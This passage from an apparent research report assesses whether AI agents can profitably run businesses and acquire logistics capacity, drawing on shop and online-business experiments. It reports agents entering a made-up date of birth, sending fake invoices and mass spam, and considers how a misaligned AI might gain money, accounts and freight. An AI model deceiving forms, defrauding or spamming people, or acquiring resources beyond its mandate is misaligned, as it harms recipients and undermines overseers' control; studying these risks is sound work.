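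| Model (five businesses each) | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | \$0 | \$89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | \$698 | \$203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | \$128 | \$256 |

GPT-6.2 Astra came first by doing very little, so the ranking is a bad guide to ability. Claude Fable 5.2 was the only model that could repeatedly find customers, but it spent too much on advertising. One of its businesses took in \$338 from same-day funeral programmes and still lost \$503. About 1.7% of the people who clicked on its ads bought something, compared with a typical 4% for businesses run by people. Three days is a very short time for a new business to become profitable, and many human founders would have lost money too.

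The losses in the table leave out the cost of running the models, which can be large. Bottleneck Labs' seven agents spent around \$2,800 on computing in 72 hours and earned nothing. On many days, running the agent at the Stockholm café cost at least as much as the café took in (Tuutti, 2026, *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*). Most days the café had fewer than ten purchases. Andon Market had spent \$40,000 of its \$100,000 by September, and its revenue was also far below its computing costs. Neither shop can be compared with an identical one managed by a human, so part of the loss may be due to rent, wages or a bad location.

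General models can run the routine parts of a small business, but current evidence suggests they can't do so profitably without help, except perhaps when the business is a vending machine and its customers are patient. This weakness matters less for logistics inside a large company, where the agent doesn't have to find customers and the trucks are already full.

### Who grants the authority

In all of these experiments, people gave the AI some authority and kept the rest. Anthropic didn't give its shopkeeper a way to pay, so a person had to approve every purchase. At Andon Market, Andon Labs legally employs the workers (Fortune, 2026). When one of them arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, Luna recommended dismissal, but people reviewed the decision and carried it out (Pandey, 2026, *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store*).

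The AI models running online businesses also ran into the limits of their authority. Faisal reports that GPT-6.2 Astra refused to accept websites' terms of service on behalf of a business and asked for human help 21 times. When a sign-up form asked for a date of birth, Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false one, but Gemini 4 Neon twice made one up.

A misaligned AI would probably be less scrupulous than Fable, so these results may understate what it could sign up for. But in Bottleneck Labs' experiment, fake invoices and thousands of spam emails brought in no revenue. The spam mainly led email providers to block one agent and an angry recipient to complain publicly about another. Those agents had little money and only three days, so an AI with more money and time might do better.

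### Buying logistics as a service

An AI could avoid most of these difficulties by paying a company that already has all five parts. *From prediction to action* (Seth, 2026) describes Amazon Supply Chain Services, which Amazon launched in 2026 to sell other businesses the use of its logistics network and forecasts. The seller supplies the algorithms, the formulation and the local knowledge, along with the trucks and drivers, and the customer needs goods, an address, an account and money.

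The account and the money are still obstacles. The 15 online businesses had a combined revenue of \$826, which wouldn't have paid for one truck at the previous section's example rate of \$1,000 per truck. An AI could have other sources of money, such as a budget from the company that uses it. It would also need a customer identity that the seller accepts. Andon Labs supplied this in its experiments, but an AI acting alone would have to get it from someone.

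Buying a service would also limit what the AI could do, because the seller decides which goods to carry and which addresses to serve, and can close an account. The AI would control only its own shipments, as it would if it hired a single truck.

### Would private data keep an AI out?

One view is that private data and relationships protect established companies. A retailer knows how much each store sells, what rates its carriers have agreed to and which customers need special treatment. Its dispatchers know whom to call when a truck breaks down at night. An AI with the same solver but without this knowledge would make worse, more expensive plans. The examples of the eggs and the canned tomatoes show how an agent can go wrong when it lacks facts that everyone on site knows. But nobody seems to have measured how much worse a logistics plan gets without a company's private data.

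The opposing view is that companies will voluntarily give agents their data and authority because it saves work. In an opinion piece, Seth writes that Delhivery, an Indian logistics company, has introduced an agent-based system to buy freight, plan and carry out shipments, and check invoices. Seth adds that DHL uses agents that automate more than 70 data fields in shipment booking, and that it reports a 40% productivity gain in one application. The piece doesn't show how much the agents may do without approval. Andon Labs has also opened Pion, the platform behind its own shops, to outside users. According to Slashdot, Pion lets people hand a whole business to agents with email, phone and bank access, although so far it is a research preview with a waiting list.

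The second view looks stronger over the next few years. Private data protects a company from outsiders, but not from an agent the company has connected to its own records. A company can also transfer its knowledge unintentionally, as in ORPilot's interview. The staff answer questions because they want a better plan, and by the end the software contains rules that only they knew. Relationships will probably take longer to transfer, because a carrier that trusts a particular dispatcher has no reason yet to trust an agent.

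Researchers could test the first view directly by giving an agent free software and public maps, but none of a retailer's records, and comparing its plans with the retailer's own. Private data would be a serious barrier if the agent's plans still cost 20% more after months of feedback, but not if the difference disappeared within weeks. The first view would also be more likely to be right if companies kept contracts and customer exceptions out of their agents' reach, or if carriers refused to deal with an agent unless a named person took responsibility.

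The best evidence for voluntary handover would be system logs in which agents make a growing share of bookings without approval. To test logistics as a service, a researcher could give an agent a budget, ask it to send an ordinary pallet between two cities without help from staff, and record how often the pallet arrived and whether the agent paid more than a small business would. Andon Labs' online businesses come closest to this test so far, but most of their revenue came from permit reports and funeral programmes, which involve little freight.
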